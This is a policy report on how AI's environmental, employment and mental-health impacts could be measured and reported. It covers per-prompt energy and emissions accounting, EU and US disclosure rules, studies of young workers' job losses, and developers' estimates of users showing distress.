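Electricity use is the easiest of AI's impacts to measure, because a supplier meters every data centre and a kilowatt-hour is the same unit everywhere. But estimates of the energy used to produce one short chatbot answer range from about 0.25 to almost 7 watt-hours. Some of the gap reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from what each estimate leaves out. A law that required developers to report "energy per request" without saying what to include would produce figures that nobody could compare.

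### From the chip to the power station

A chatbot runs on specialised chips, called accelerators, in servers that also need ordinary processors and memory. Providers keep spare servers switched on for surges in demand, and these draw power even when idle. The data centre also uses electricity for cooling and power conversion. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the data centre's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment. Google's average PUE is 1.09, so overhead adds 9% to the electricity its computing equipment uses.

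Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured each part for Google's Gemini app. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours. Accelerators took 0.14 of this, processors and memory 0.06, idle machines 0.02 and overhead 0.02. Many earlier studies counted only the accelerators. When the Google team did the same, using only its most efficient data centres, the figure fell to 0.10. Two of the team called this "an optimistic scenario at best", according to RCR Wireless' *What's the environmental cost of that Gemini prompt?*

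These formulas, slightly simplified from Google's, turn electricity into emissions and water:

**Energy per request** = (electricity used by the machines × PUE) ÷ number of requests

**Emissions per request** = energy per request × grid emission factor + (direct and hardware emissions ÷ number of requests)

**Water per request** = machines' electricity per request × water usage effectiveness

The grid emission factor is the amount of greenhouse gas released in generating one kilowatt-hour of electricity. Hardware emissions come mostly from making the chips and servers, and the company spreads them over the time the machines are in use. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres of water a data centre consumes per kilowatt-hour of computing. Google's WUE is 1.15.

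### How one prompt can have two footprints

A company can choose between two grid emission factors. The location-based factor is the average for the grids that supply its data centres. With the market-based factor, the company gets credit for clean electricity it has bought by contract, even though the contract doesn't change which power stations feed the building at a given moment. In 2024 Google's location-based factor was 345 grams per kilowatt-hour and its market-based factor was 94.

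The table applies both to Google's 0.24 watt-hours, or 0.00024 kilowatt-hours. Google puts direct and hardware emissions at 0.010 grams per prompt.

| What the figure includes | Calculation | Grams of CO₂ equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, market-based | 0.00024 × 94 | 0.023 |
| The same, plus direct and hardware emissions | 0.023 + 0.010 | 0.033 |
| Electricity, location-based | 0.00024 × 345 | 0.083 |
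| The same, plus direct and hardware emissions | 0.083 + 0.010 | 0.093 |

For the same prompt on the same machines, the highest figure is four times the lowest. Both grid factors follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the usual standard for reporting corporate emissions. Google's published figure of 0.03 grams corresponds to the second row.

The location-based factor is better for an indicator of harm. Between 2023 and 2024 Google's market-based factor fell by 30% and its location-based factor by 6%, so most of the apparent improvement came from contracts. Some contracts pay for wind farms that nobody would otherwise have built, and a company deserves credit for those. Others are for certificates from plants that have been running for decades, and these contracts do very little to reduce emissions. A rule could require both figures and make the location-based one the headline.

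Training is harder to include in a figure per request, because its share depends on how many requests the model eventually answers. If training a model emits 10,000 tonnes, it adds 1 gram per request over 10 billion requests, but only 0.1 grams over 100 billion. Even the smaller amount would roughly double the highest figure in the table. Nobody knows the total number of requests until the company retires the model, so training belongs in a separate annual total.

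Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres of water per prompt covers cooling at the data centre but not the water that power stations evaporate. If the stations evaporated two litres per kilowatt-hour, a rate chosen for illustration, each prompt would account for another 0.48 millilitres, nearly tripling the total.

### What developers have published

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) summarises a life-cycle study of its Mistral Large 2 model, carried out with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's ecological transition agency. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has given a figure for ChatGPT, which CBS News reported alongside Google's. Elsworth and colleagues point out that he did not explain how OpenAI arrived at its figure.

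| | Google | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median Gemini text prompt | Average ChatGPT query | 400-token answer from Le Chat |
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | 0.34 Wh | Not given |
| Emissions | 0.03 g | Not given | 1.14 g |
| Water | 0.26 ml | About 0.3 ml | 45 ml |
| Grid factor | Market-based | Not stated | Location-based |
| Hardware manufacture | In emissions only | Not stated | Included |
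| Training | Excluded | Not stated | Excluded from this figure |

Mistral's emissions per answer are 38 times Google's and its water use is about 170 times as high, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Mistral's are for a 400-token answer, roughly 300 words, and the median Gemini answer may be shorter. Mistral also counts water used further up the supply chain. The models differ in size too, and Mistral found that impacts grow roughly in proportion to size. Without a common method, readers can't tell how much of the gap is real.

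Mistral also published a total for Large 2 as of January 2025, at 20,400 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water. The announcement calls this the footprint of training, but ITPro's *Mistral's new sustainability tracker tool* explains that it also covers 18 months of use. TechSpot's *How much pollution does AI create?* reports that training and use together made up 85.5% of the emissions and 91% of the water. Mistral suggests that governments could require separate figures for training and for each request, but its own total combines training and use, so readers cannot work out the training figure.

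Two other consultancies reviewed Mistral's study, but they could not fill gaps in the data. Mistral had to approximate the impact of making the chips, and Carbone 4 called for more openness from suppliers such as Nvidia. No independent organisation had verified Google's numbers when TechRepublic's *Google Claims One Gemini AI Prompt Uses Five Drops of Water* covered them.

### Why a median cannot become a company total

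Multiplying Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a typical prompt by the number of prompts would probably give far too low an estimate of Gemini's total electricity use. To get the figure, Google calculates the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranks the models from lowest to highest, and reports the average for the model that handles the middle prompt. Elsworth and colleagues chose this method because a small number of very demanding prompts would distort an ordinary average. That makes sense for describing a typical prompt, but a total also has to include the electricity those demanding prompts use.

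Suppose a service has a small model that uses 0.2 watt-hours per prompt and a large one that uses 2.

| | Small model handles 49% of prompts | Small model handles 51% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Median by Google's method | 2.0 Wh | 0.2 Wh |
| Mean | 1.118 Wh | 1.082 Wh |
| Total for a billion prompts | 1,118 MWh | 1,082 MWh |

Moving 2% of the prompts to the small model cuts the median by 90% and the total by 3%. Multiplying the median in the right-hand column by a billion gives 200 megawatt-hours, less than a fifth of the true total.

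Google reported that the median energy used per text prompt fell 33-fold in a year, and attributed most of this to better models and some to fuller use of its machines. Its models very likely became much more efficient. But the median does not show how much the average fell or measure total electricity use, which can rise if people send more prompts. It also excludes images, video and long research tasks, which may need much more energy.

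A reporting rule should require developers to report their total electricity use and the number of requests, so that anyone can calculate the mean per request. Google must already have both figures for Gemini, because its method starts by adding up the electricity used by every machine that serves the app.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record each model's energy consumption in their technical documentation. A developer that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used. The AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation, but the public and companies that build products on the model have no right to the energy figure.

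The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires large companies to publish their energy use and emissions every year, but only for the company as a whole, so one figure can cover both a search engine and a chatbot. The EU recently narrowed the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. A developer with a few hundred staff would be exempt, however much electricity its models used.

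The most detailed reporting duty applies to operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power, who must report to a European database by 15 May each year. They report total energy use, the energy used by computing equipment, water use, reused heat and renewable electricity, among other things. The European Commission publishes the data only in aggregate.

Compliance in the first reporting round, in 2024, was poor. EY and Borderstep's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability* (2025), written for the Commission, counted 770 reporting data centres out of an estimated 2,199, or 35%. Six member states supplied no usable figures. The share of data centres that reported was 73% in Germany, 15% in Ireland and 7% in Sweden. The true compliance rate is uncertain, because the estimated total relies partly on a voluntary directory and may include sites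 too small to have to report. Only 608 of the 770 were confirmed to be over the reporting threshold.

Coverage was probably even lower when measured by electricity use. The average reporting site used 19.8 gigawatt-hours, so 770 such sites would use about 15 terawatt-hours. Data centres in the EU used around 68 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The figures are for different years, but a year's growth cannot explain a gap that large.

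Some of the reported data look wrong. Operators reported an average of about 17,000 kilowatts of installed computing power per site, which would use 150 gigawatt-hours in a year at full load, but they reported that the computing equipment used an average of only 15 gigawatt-hours. EY and Borderstep suspect that outliers or confusion over units distorted some of the averages. The Green Web Foundation, a non-profit that collects sustainability data on hosting companies, knew of no consequences for operators that failed to report.

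In September 2026 the Commission proposed a public label for each of these data centres. National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026) explains that a central database would issue the first labels by August 2027, unless the European Parliament or the Council objected within two months. A PUE of 1.15 or less would earn an A for energy overhead. For water, a WUE of 0.1 or less would earn an A, and a WUE above 1.0 would earn a G, the lowest grade. Google's worldwide averages would get an A for energy overhead and a G for water. Evaporating water for cooling saves electricity, so a company can improve one grade by worsening the other.

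Labels will help customers to compare buildings, but the grades are ratios, so they don't show how much a site consumes. A small data centre and one a thousand times its size can both have a PUE of 1.1. The ratio can also get worse when consumption falls. If more efficient chips cut computing electricity from 100 units to 80 and overhead stays at 10, PUE rises from 1.10 to 1.125. Other data about each site will stay confidential, and the scheme does not separate AI from other computing or one customer from another.

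### What American law requires

California's climate disclosure law, SB 253, applies to American companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue, including the largest AI developers. From 2026, they must publish their direct emissions and emissions from purchased electricity, and from 2027 they must also publish emissions from the rest of their value chain.

The second date matters more for AI. When a developer rents servers, the cloud company buys the electricity, so the emissions usually appear in the developer's accounts as part of its value chain. A developer that rents all its computing could therefore truthfully report very little in 2026. Even the later figure will cover the whole company, including offices and flights, and the law does not require companies to report energy or water use.

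The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a climate disclosure rule in 2024, suspended it while companies and states challenged it in court, and stopped defending it in March 2025. The state laws on frontier AI address catastrophic risk and don't require developers to report energy use.

### Why the rules fall short, and industry's reply

Le Goff (2025) argues in *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* that European law does not capture most of AI's environmental footprint. The AI Act's documentation focuses on developing a model and largely neglects the energy needed to run it, often a significant part of the total. The Act's other environmental provisions rely on voluntary codes. He adds that the sustainability reporting directive imposes no sanctions itself, and the EU has postponed a separate directive that would require large companies to look for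 environmental damage in their supply chains. Environmental assessments of new data centres consider one site at a time and miss the cumulative effect of building many.

He is right about the AI Act, and the cuts to sustainability reporting have strengthened his case. But his account of data centres focuses on voluntary guidelines and planning procedures and does not discuss the compulsory database. Data centres already have meters and a legal duty to report. The EU lacks enforcement and a way to connect a building's electricity use to the models running in it.

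The *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, in which several developers commented on a draft of the EU's Code of Practice, objects that energy reporting lacks "agreed-upon methodologies". It proposes "industry-supported estimate bands" instead of detailed figures, and warns that disclosing the locations of data centres would create security risks.

The point about methods is fair, and Mistral also says that no standard exists for language models. The lack of a standard is a reason for a regulator to choose a method. Google has since published formulas that another company could follow, and a rule can settle in a sentence the remaining disputes over choices such as which grid factor to use.

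Reporting estimates in bands would make the figures much less useful. A developer in a band from 100 to 1,000 gigawatt-hours could increase its consumption ninefold and still report the same band. Estonia submitted ranges for three data centres in the first European round, and EY and Borderstep had to leave them out of the analysis. The security objection is also weak, because European law already requires operators to publish the municipality of each data centre, and a company-wide total doesn't reveal any location.

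The trade association DIGITALEUROPE's *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026) opposes minimum performance standards because there aren't yet several years of reliable data. This lack of data may justify delaying the standards, on which the Commission is consulting until 14 December 2026, but it also makes reporting more urgent.

### Who has the readings

Google can measure the energy use, water use and emissions of a Gemini prompt because it owns the app, the model, the servers and many of the buildings. A developer that rents its computing knows how many accelerators it rented and for how long, but depends on other companies for the rest of the data. The cloud company can meter the servers, and the owner of the building has the electricity and water bills.

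A colocation data centre rents out space, power and cooling for customers' own servers. EY and Borderstep say that colocation operators may lack access to data about the servers they house, and that this is one reason why some did not report. Colocation sites made up 54% of the data centres that did report. DIGITALEUROPE (2024) had asked the Commission to clarify which figures colocation operators would be able to disclose.

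Businesses that use AI have even less access to energy measurements. *How Do Companies Manage the Environmental Sustainability of AI?* (Sampatsing, Vos and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 11 people at 10 organisations in the Netherlands in 2024. One organisation monitored environmental effects, and four others tracked how many tokens they used. The sample is small, but it suggests that a regulator would learn little by collecting energy figures from businesses that use AI.

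A reporting duty on developers needs a matching duty on their suppliers. Cloud companies would have to give each large AI customer the metered electricity use of its servers, along with each site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), water usage effectiveness (WUE) and location-based grid emission factor. Where a supplier had no meter reading, the developer could estimate electricity use from machine-hours and state what share of its total was estimated.

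### How the indicator performs on the five questions

The harm is clearest for greenhouse gases, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate equally wherever a power station emits it. Electricity use is only a proxy for harm, since a kilowatt-hour does far more damage on a coal-heavy grid than on a low-carbon one. Using a million litres of water matters much more in a drought-prone valley than beside a large river, so a national total could hide the harm. Developers should report water use by river basin, or at least give the share consumed in areas of high water stress.

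Energy is measured in kilowatt-hours, emissions in tonnes and water in litres. Reports should give the yearly total first, because it shows the size of the impact. There is less agreement on how to report impact per use, because a "request" may be a one-line question or an hour of work by an AI agent. Tokens generated would be a better unit for text, with separate counts for images and video.

Developers need a convention for attributing a shared data centre's electricity use, as investors do for dividing up a company's emissions. Suppose a data centre uses 100 gigawatt-hours in a year, 90 of them for computing, and a developer's machines use 30 of the 90. The developer would report a third of the building's total, or 33.3 gigawatt-hours. Like the investors' shares, this figure does not estimate how much extra electricity use the models caused. The cloud company could also report the same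 electricity, as long as nobody added the two figures together.

The readings exist, although several companies hold them. An outside auditor could check most of the result by comparing a building's total with its electricity and water bills, and the developer's share with the cloud company's metering and invoices. The exception is hardware manufacture, because chipmakers publish too little for anyone to confirm the estimate. Until they publish more, developers should report that estimate on a separate line, so that it does not make the figure for running the chips less accurate.

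## Job losses

Governments publish good employment figures, but these don't show how many jobs AI has eliminated, because nothing records why an employer decided not to hire someone. Frontier developers know in some detail which kinds of work people do with their models. This information helps researchers study employment, but it doesn't show how many jobs have been lost.

### Why nobody sees the whole effect

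Suppose an insurer employs 100 claims clerks and buys a chatbot that runs on a frontier model. Over the next year, 12 clerks resign or retire, and the insurer doesn't replace them. The developer sees several hundred thousand conversations about insurance claims. The insurer knows it needs fewer clerks, but it has dismissed nobody. The statistical office sees 12 fewer clerks but doesn't know that a chatbot was involved, and the people who would have been hired don't know that they missed out on a job.

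Even the insurer can't be sure how many of the 12 lost posts were due to AI. If customers made fewer claims that year, the insurer might have left five of the posts empty anyway, so AI would account for seven. If it also hired three people to supervise the chatbot, the net loss would be four. A reporting rule would have to specify which of these three figures to report. Only the 12 comes straight from the payroll.

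### Asking employers

In March 2025, New York became the first state to include a box for "technological innovation or automation" on the form that employers file before a mass layoff. An employer that ticks the box must name the technology, according to National Law Review. More than 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, filed notices in the first year. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Related Layoffs Test New York's Ability to Track Job Losses* (2026) reports that none of them ticked the box, which a state spokesperson confirmed.

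Employers have been much more willing to mention AI elsewhere. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the reasons companies give for cutting staff. It found that American employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts between January and November 2026, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

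Another tracker, SkillSyncer, had recorded 267 rounds of layoffs by July 2026, and employers cited AI or automation in 56% of them, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). SkillSyncer's percentage is based on rounds of layoffs, while Challenger's is based on jobs, so a layoff of 10,000 people counts the same as a layoff of 50 in SkillSyncer's figure.

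A company with falling sales, or one that hired too many people a few years ago, has a reason to exaggerate AI's role in its layoffs, because investors may prefer to hear that it is modernising. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has called AI a convenient scapegoat, arguing that until December 2025 it wasn't good enough to do the jobs that companies were cutting. He invests in AI companies, so he has his own reasons for saying this.

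Employers have incentives not to tick the box on an official form. Doing so could anger staff, bring bad publicity and give legislators evidence for new taxes. New taxes are a practical concern in New York, where Senator Michelle Hinchey's first bill on the subject, in 2025, would have taxed companies that replaced workers with AI. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, adds that employers lack clear guidance on what counts and whether they have to answer. A manager who isn't sure will probably leave the box blank.

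New York's count of zero is therefore almost certainly too low. Challenger's total could be too high or too low, because it is based on whatever employers chose to announce.

### The newer laws and bills

Other legislatures have asked for more detail, as have New York's own lawmakers.

| Rule | What employers must report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notice | Whether technology contributed to the layoffs, and which technology | In force since March 2025 |
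| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Whether layoffs are connected to AI or other technological change | In force since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 | Number of layoffs due wholly or substantially to automation, the work affected and the type of technology | Signed September 2026; takes effect in 2027 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Yearly estimates of workers displaced or hired, hours changed and posts left unfilled because of AI | Passed by the legislature in June 2026; unsigned in late August |
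| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Layoffs, hiring and retraining linked to AI | Before Congress |

California's law comes closest to a periodic indicator, because the state must publish a quarterly summary of the layoffs that employers attribute to technology. National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as its starting date, whereas Giella gives July. The law covers layoffs of 50 or more people at sites that have employed at least 75, so the insurer's 12 empty posts would not appear. Mondaq's *AI In The Empire State, Two Bills Could Create New Compliance Obligations* (2026) mentions that California has also announced a public tracker that uses unemployment insurance claims. The tracker doesn't depend on employers' explanations, but it too will miss people who were never hired.

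The New York bill would capture those 12 posts, because it would require employers to report jobs they decided not to refill. It would apply to businesses with more than 50 employees and to all publicly traded ones, with fines of up to $500 a day for failing to report. The labour department would publish the totals by sector, region and size of business. In late August its supporters were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Giella's December account of state rules does not list it.

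Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the federal bill in November 2025. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI job losses to the Department of Labor, which would publish the data every quarter (Broadband Breakfast, *Senators Introduce Bill Requiring Transparency on AI Job Losses*, 2025). The Senate referred the bill to a committee, and three members of the House introduced their own version in June 2026. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

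These rules also set different tests of causation, so adding up companies' answers would not give a meaningful total. A company that dismisses 60 people mainly because sales have collapsed, and slightly because of new software, should tick New York's box but would probably not have to mention technology in California. The New York bill covers jobs displaced "in whole or in part" by AI, which is a looser test than California's "substantial part".

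The US Census Bureau's regular business survey shows how much a question's wording can affect reported AI use. About 10% of firms said they used AI in producing goods or services, but about 18% said yes when the Bureau broadened the question to any business function. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write job adverts could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. The survey's earliest figure, from September 2023, was 3.7%, according to Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*. A chart running from 3.7% to 18% would mix real growth with the effect of the broader question.

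### The gap between young workers

The best-known evidence that AI has reduced employment comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could help with or take over.

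Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups. In the other three it grew by about 10%. If exposed occupations had kept pace, an initial 100 young workers would have become 110 instead of 89:

**Shortfall** = (110 − 89) ÷ 110 = 19%

Total employment among young workers fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline in exposed ones. The 19% figure therefore doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Older workers in exposed occupations showed no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

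The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed occupations. Young workers left their jobs at a lower rate than before, and the rate fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Layoff notices would therefore miss most of this effect even if every employer filled them in honestly.

Whether AI caused the gap is much less certain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not causal estimates. They compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth and adjusted for other differences between the two groups.

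| Differences allowed for | Shortfall in employment growth, ages 22–25 | Could chance explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 percentage points | Very unlikely |
| Remote work | 15.2 points | Very unlikely |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9.1 points | Possibly |
| Remote work, graduates and interest rates | 8.0 points | Quite possibly |

Controlling for education halves the gap. Something other than AI may have hurt graduate occupations, such as the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom. Or AI may be best at the formal knowledge people learn at university, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The table doesn't show which explanation is right. The gap is also wider in the ADP data than in national surveys, and exposed occupations already had different trends from other occupations during the pandemic.

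### Remote work and graduate unemployment

Lambert and Schindler (*The Broken Ladder*, 2026) argue that studies like this one may attribute the effects of remote work to AI. Remote work makes junior staff harder to supervise and slows their learning, so a firm has less reason to hire them. The occupations most suited to remote work are largely the ones most exposed to AI. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they were identical, with software developers near the top of both and electricians near the bottom.

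To separate the effects of AI and remote work on junior hiring, Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new-hire records from CVs and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. Considered separately, AI exposure and remote work each predicted a drop of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025, when they compared occupations well above average on that measure with those well below. When they included both in the same model, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

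Peter Cappelli, who has observed that junior staff lose out when senior colleagues stay at home, told Fortune (2026) that the paper's measures of remote work were very indirect. In a separate test that partly answers this criticism, Lambert and Schindler found that firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired fewer juniors. They had no equivalent record of which firms had adopted AI.

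For the second row of the table above, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, and most of the gap they had found remained. Their paper counts young people in work, while Lambert and Schindler's measures the junior share of new hires. The payroll data also run to June 2026, so they include months in which firms had better AI tools. Remote work very probably explains some of the decline in junior hiring, but it is too early to say that it explains nearly all.

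A third study, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), examined unemployment among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. It used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. Because graduate unemployment always rises in summer, it compared June, July and August 2026 with the same months of earlier years.

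Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates. The rate was 7.3%, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr. TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* gives a range of 6.3% to 7.8% for previous summers since 2022. The rate also didn't rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase. They did find some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations suited to remote work.

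This result is compatible with the payroll study. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a shop manager isn't unemployed, but exposed occupations have one fewer young worker. Unemployment figures can therefore stay level while AI changes which jobs are open to young people. A household survey also reaches relatively few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest effect.

Other studies disagree about who is affected. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found that the decline fell on young workers without degrees, although unemployment among graduates in more exposed occupations also rose, by 0.55 percentage points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible effect on total employment. It also cites a study of one online freelance marketplace, where writing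 jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release.

AI has probably made it harder for some young people to enter exposed occupations, but the evidence is too weak to estimate how many jobs have been lost because of it. The evidence for separate estimates for Claude or ChatGPT is even weaker, since most of these studies measure exposure to language models in general.

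### How developers classify work

Developers have data that economists lack, namely records of what people actually ask their models to do. Anthropic regularly publishes an Economic Index of the tasks for which people use Claude. Anthropic (2026) describes the core of the method, which is to have Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts. In outline, it works like this:

1. The company takes a sample of conversations and removes identifying details.
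2. A language model reads each conversation and answers the questions, such as which work task it concerns and how far the user has handed the task over to the AI.
3. Software matches the tasks to occupations, using O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation.
4. The company publishes totals and leaves out tasks with too few conversations, which makes it harder to identify anyone.

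Suppose someone asks Claude to write to a customer whose parcel is late. The model might label this as answering a customer's complaint, and the software would add one to the total for customer service representatives. Researchers would learn that people use Claude for this work, but they wouldn't see the customer's name or the letter.

The Index also divides use into "automative", where Claude does the task in a person's place, and "augmentative", where it helps the person do it. In its January 2026 Index report, Anthropic identified more than 3,000 work tasks, but the ten most common accounted for 24% of the conversations, and most of the frequent tasks involved coding.

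OpenAI's usage data, called Signals, also rely on automated classification and a minimum group size. The company publishes regular updates that anyone can download, according to its *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*.

### Why use is not displacement

Someone answering a complaint about a late parcel may be a small shop owner who has always answered complaints herself, rather than a customer service representative. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) analysed more than 800,000 messages from American ChatGPT users for OpenAI. Of the messages they could link to a particular occupation, 43.5% concerned tasks from an occupation other than the user's own. These made up 16.8% of all work messages, which implies that fewer than two in five work messages could be linked to a particular occupation.

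Even when the classification is right, the same use can have different effects on employment. Suppose a second insurer has as many chatbot conversations as the first, but keeps all 100 clerks and settles claims in two days instead of ten. The developer's logs would look the same for both insurers.

A developer could try to estimate job losses from how much its model is used, but the result would look precise while depending almost entirely on its assumptions. If the model did ten million bookkeeping tasks in a year, and each would have taken a person six minutes, it saved a million hours of work. At 1,800 hours a year, that equals about 556 full-time bookkeepers. But if half of those tasks came from small businesses that otherwise wouldn't have kept proper books, the figure drops to 278, and if the bookkeepers used the saved time to take on more clients, it could be zero.

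Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that it had lacked information about Claude's effects outside users' sessions, and it has started surveying users about changes in their work. Such a survey can show whether respondents expect to lose their jobs, but it can't reach someone an insurer decided not to hire as a clerk unless that person uses Claude. A developer can see both AI use and hiring decisions only in its own workforce, where AI already does some of the research.

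### What a developer could report

A legislature could reasonably require developers to report every quarter how much their systems are used for each work task, by region, with automation and assistance counted separately. The reports should include totals as well as percentages, because a task's share of conversations can fall while its use rises.

As with energy, the amount of text generated is a better unit than the number of conversations, so developers should report it for each task. They should report use through their own apps separately from use through other companies' products, where they process the requests but may not know which employer is using the model or where it operates. If someone runs a downloaded model on their own computers, the developer has no data on that use to report.

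Brynjolfsson and colleagues have already used such figures, combining Anthropic's data with the payroll records to examine automation, assistance and total use together. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about ten percentage points weaker for each standard deviation (a measure of how much occupations vary) of additional automation. The link weakened with age. Among workers in their forties, more assistance went with slightly stronger growth. These are only correlations, but a simple rating of what AI could do would not have revealed them.

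Officials could also use regular figures to decide where to look for job losses. If automated bookkeeping doubled in Ohio, the state could check whether firms there were hiring fewer bookkeepers, without waiting for a mass layoff.

Anthropic and OpenAI already publish much of this voluntarily, so a legal duty would add little to their costs. It would make them use the same categories. This matters most for automation, because developers have an interest in classifying doubtful cases as assistance. The regulator could check their classifiers by giving every developer the same few thousand test conversations, already classified by human reviewers, and publishing each classifier's error rate. A developer that changed its classifier would also have to reclassify the previous quarter's sample.

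To study whether AI causes job losses, researchers would need to know which employers use AI and how much. *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining*, the University of Warwick's announcement of Lambert and Schindler's paper, includes a call for detailed data on workplace AI adoption for this purpose. Developers and the companies that sell products built on their models could give the statistical office confidential usage totals for each large business customer. The office could then link these totals to the payroll and tax records it already holds, and compare hiring at similar firms before and after they adopted AI. Danish researchers have done something similar with surveys of AI use.

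Even linked records would leave some doubt about the cause of job losses, because firms that adopt AI may differ from those that don't. For instance, they may already have been planning to shrink. Linked records would still be better evidence than a tick-box. The statistical office could add a confidential question about posts that employers had left unfilled because of AI. Employers would have less reason to hide the answer if only the office could see which company gave it.

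## Harm to users' mental health

Developers' chat logs may hold the only record of a user's state of mind. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, her closest friend and her therapist did not know how ill she was. She had been confiding in ChatGPT, which her family learned only months after her death, when the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation on her laptop.

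No hospital or statistical office could have counted that conversation. Only the company that runs a chatbot can search all its users' conversations for similar signs, so any estimate of how common they are has to come from that company. OpenAI has published an estimate, but it counts users who seem to be in distress and doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT harmed.

### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many users show signs of three problems in a given week. The first is psychosis or mania, in which people may lose touch with reality or become abnormally elated and restless. The other two are suicidal planning or intent, and emotional reliance, an attachment to the chatbot that may come at the expense of a person's relationships, obligations or well-being.

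| Possible problem | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people showed signs of more than one problem, so adding the rows would count them more than once.

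To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of the conversations it was looking for, and outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions. Its detection system then flagged conversations that seemed to fit. OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the result significantly. It also said that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved, and that later figures might not be comparable with these. The announcement includes no margin of error and no figures for how often the system flags a conversation wrongly or misses one that fits the definitions.

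ChatGPT has so many users that even these small percentages represent a large number of people. NPR applied the 0.15% rate to 900 million weekly users and estimated that 1.35 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent. This estimate is a rough guide at best, because it combines a rate from 2025 with a user count quoted in August 2026 and assumes that the system flagged no one by mistake.

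OpenAI does not appear to have updated the estimates since. It has published other figures, but they don't show how many users are in distress. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI's newer models followed safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. OpenAI's first report on teenagers, from October 2026, put their average time on ChatGPT at under 15 minutes a day, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

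In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues used a language model to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In roughly one in 1,300 (about 0.08%), they found a severe risk that the conversation would distort the user's view of reality. This rate is close to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania, but the two are not directly comparable. Anthropic counted conversations rather than users, who can each have dozens of conversations in a week, and the companies defined the problem differently.

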